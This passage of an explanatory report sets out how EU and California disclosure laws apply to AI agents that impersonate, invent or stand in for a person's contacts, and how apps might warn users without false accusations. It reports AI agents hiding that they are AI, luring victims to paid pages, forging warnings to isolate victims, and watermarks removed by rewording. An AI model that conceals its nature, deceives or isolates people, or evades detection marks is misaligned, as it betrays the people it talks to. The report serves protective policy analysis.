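Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph covers providers, meaning those who develop an AI system or have one developed, and market it or put it into service under their own name. Providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that they learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The only exceptions are systems that are obviously AI and some that the law authorises for fighting crime, such as an AI undercover agent.

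The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that manage someone's correspondence. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If Alice lets an agent answer her messages, her friends should learn that an AI is writing on her behalf. A label at the top of an email would satisfy the duty, but a line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or the vague word "assistant" would not.

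One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people may become emotionally attached. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. Gressel and colleagues' models never disclosed that they were AI, which is the behavior this rule is meant to prevent.

Under the guidelines, the duty doesn't cover messages that a person has "properly reviewed" and sent as the main party to the conversation. Having the chance to review them isn't enough, so the duty probably still applies if Alice sends the drafts without reading them, though her friends couldn't tell whether she had read them. A worker who picks one of three drafts, as on the fake dating apps, might claim to have reviewed it, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as proper review. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

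Alice has no duty to disclose as a user, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The company that makes her agent is still responsible for its design. Someone who regularly makes money from scams can't rely on this exemption, because the European Commission treats any activity that regularly earns someone money as professional.

A scammer who builds an agent from an open-source model is probably a provider too. Article 50 covers open-source systems, and an organisation that develops an agent for its own use counts as a provider. Article 50 also covers providers outside the EU if their intended targets are in the EU. But it doesn't explicitly cover models, so the company that released the model may have no duty to make it identify itself as AI.

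Two further parts of Article 50 could help to expose a false contact:

- Professional users must disclose deep fakes, which could include a scammer's video call with a copied face. The matching rule for text covers only publications that inform the public, not private chats.
- Providers of generative systems must mark their output, including text, in a form that software can detect. The Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, but it did not delay the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

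A program on the user's phone could look for such marks in incoming messages. But short messages leave little room for a watermark, and Sadasivan and colleagues found that rewording removes most watermarks. The marking rule exempts tools that only help with standard editing, so a message need not be marked if a friend only used AI to correct its spelling.

Platforms have no duty under Article 50 to search their users' contacts for other people's agents. The European Commission says a service that only carries AI content isn't responsible for disclosing it, though it encourages such services to preserve labels and help people recognise the content. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected breach. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

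Systems that serve only scientific research are exempt from Article 50. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. The article would therefore probably allow an experiment in which AI agents replace a person's contacts, though an ethics committee might still reject it.

### California's bot and chatbot laws

A narrower California rule from 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly adds that a person who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot isn't liable.

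This law would cover the accounts that flirted with Majado on X and steered him towards paid pages, if they were bots. It would not cover an agent that befriended someone to learn their secrets or to isolate them. The law also defines a bot as an account that is wholly or almost wholly automated, which would exclude a friend who lets an agent write half of their messages. AB 410 would have amended the law, but a committee shelved the bill in August 2025.

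The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that these are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the company offering it must clearly say that it isn't one. The law lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 1,000 users of a fake dating app each proved an injury from one violation, the company would owe at least $1 million.

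SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available in California. That description fits the fake dating apps well, but it is a poor fit for a scammer who runs agents on WhatsApp or a friend who uses a writing tool. The table shows how the three rules apply to each kind of contact.

| Rule | Invented contact | Impersonated contact | Delegated contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the friend properly reviews each message |
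| California's bot law | If the aim is a sale or a vote | If the aim is a sale or a vote | Rarely |
| California's SB 243 | If the service itself supplies the agent | Unlikely | Unlikely |

### Would a hostile operator comply?

Someone already committing fraud has little reason to obey a labelling rule. Stanford HAI argued in 2021 that California's bot law needed a specific test to be enforceable. It proposed a token naming the product and its owner to provide that test. But an operator who builds an agent can leave the token out. A person could also forge a token and pretend to be a bot to escape blame.

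The rules are more likely to work on companies that sell writing agents to the public, because regulators can identify and fine them. Disclosure is therefore most useful for delegated contacts, which technical tests are worst at finding. For example, if OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages sends messages in the EU that the user hasn't reviewed, the guidelines appear to require it to disclose itself, which it does not do now.

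Labels could also make hostile agents more convincing. Once people are used to honest agents identifying themselves as AI, they may assume an unlabeled contact is human.

### What a false warning could do

Suppose an app tells a man that 12 of his 50 contacts are probably AI agents, when all 50 are people. He might stop answering an old friend, who would never learn why. Someone who already believes that impostors have replaced their family could take the message as proof.

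Such mistakes would be common if a platform screened everyone. In the earlier example of ten million users, about 32,000 people got a false alarm, more than 300 for each victim found.

The app could instead ask the user to verify a contact without suggesting that the contact is fake. A message such as "You haven't confirmed who this is. Compare safety numbers when you next meet" is true whether the contact is a person or an agent. Signal's alert about a changed safety number works similarly, reporting the change and leaving the user to find out why. If each of the 32,000 people spent ten minutes on a check, the total would be about 5,300 hours, or 54 hours for each victim found. That is a substantial burden, but a smaller one than 32,000 accusations would be.

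Several choices could reduce the harm further:

- The app could send the same reminder to all users from time to time, so that receiving one would not imply suspicion.
- It could suggest starting with relatives and neighbours the user has met. In an ordinary circle, the first check would then probably confirm a real friend, which might reassure an anxious user.
- It could avoid showing a score such as "87% likely to be AI", which many people would read as a verdict even when the base rate makes it nearly worthless.
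- It could ask for a check before the user sends money or private photographs, when a missed agent would do the most damage.

A gentle reminder may be too weak for a real victim. Gressel and colleagues' volunteers readily accepted an agent's excuses, and a victim may ask the agent whether the reminder matters. When a platform has direct evidence, such as "This account sent the same request for money to 40 people", it should present that instead of a general suspicion. A human reviewer can check the evidence before the platform sends it. The accused contact should also have a way to appeal, as Instagram users do.

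Operators could misuse warnings too. An agent might forge a warning about a real friend to make the victim drop one of the few real people left. Warnings should therefore appear in a part of the app that contacts can't write to, and should never tell the user to cut someone off before checking.

A suspicion that a real friend is letting an agent write their messages is harder to handle, because no test can settle it, not even a meeting or a matching safety number. Unless the agent has disclosed itself, an app should probably not warn the user, and should leave them to ask the friend.
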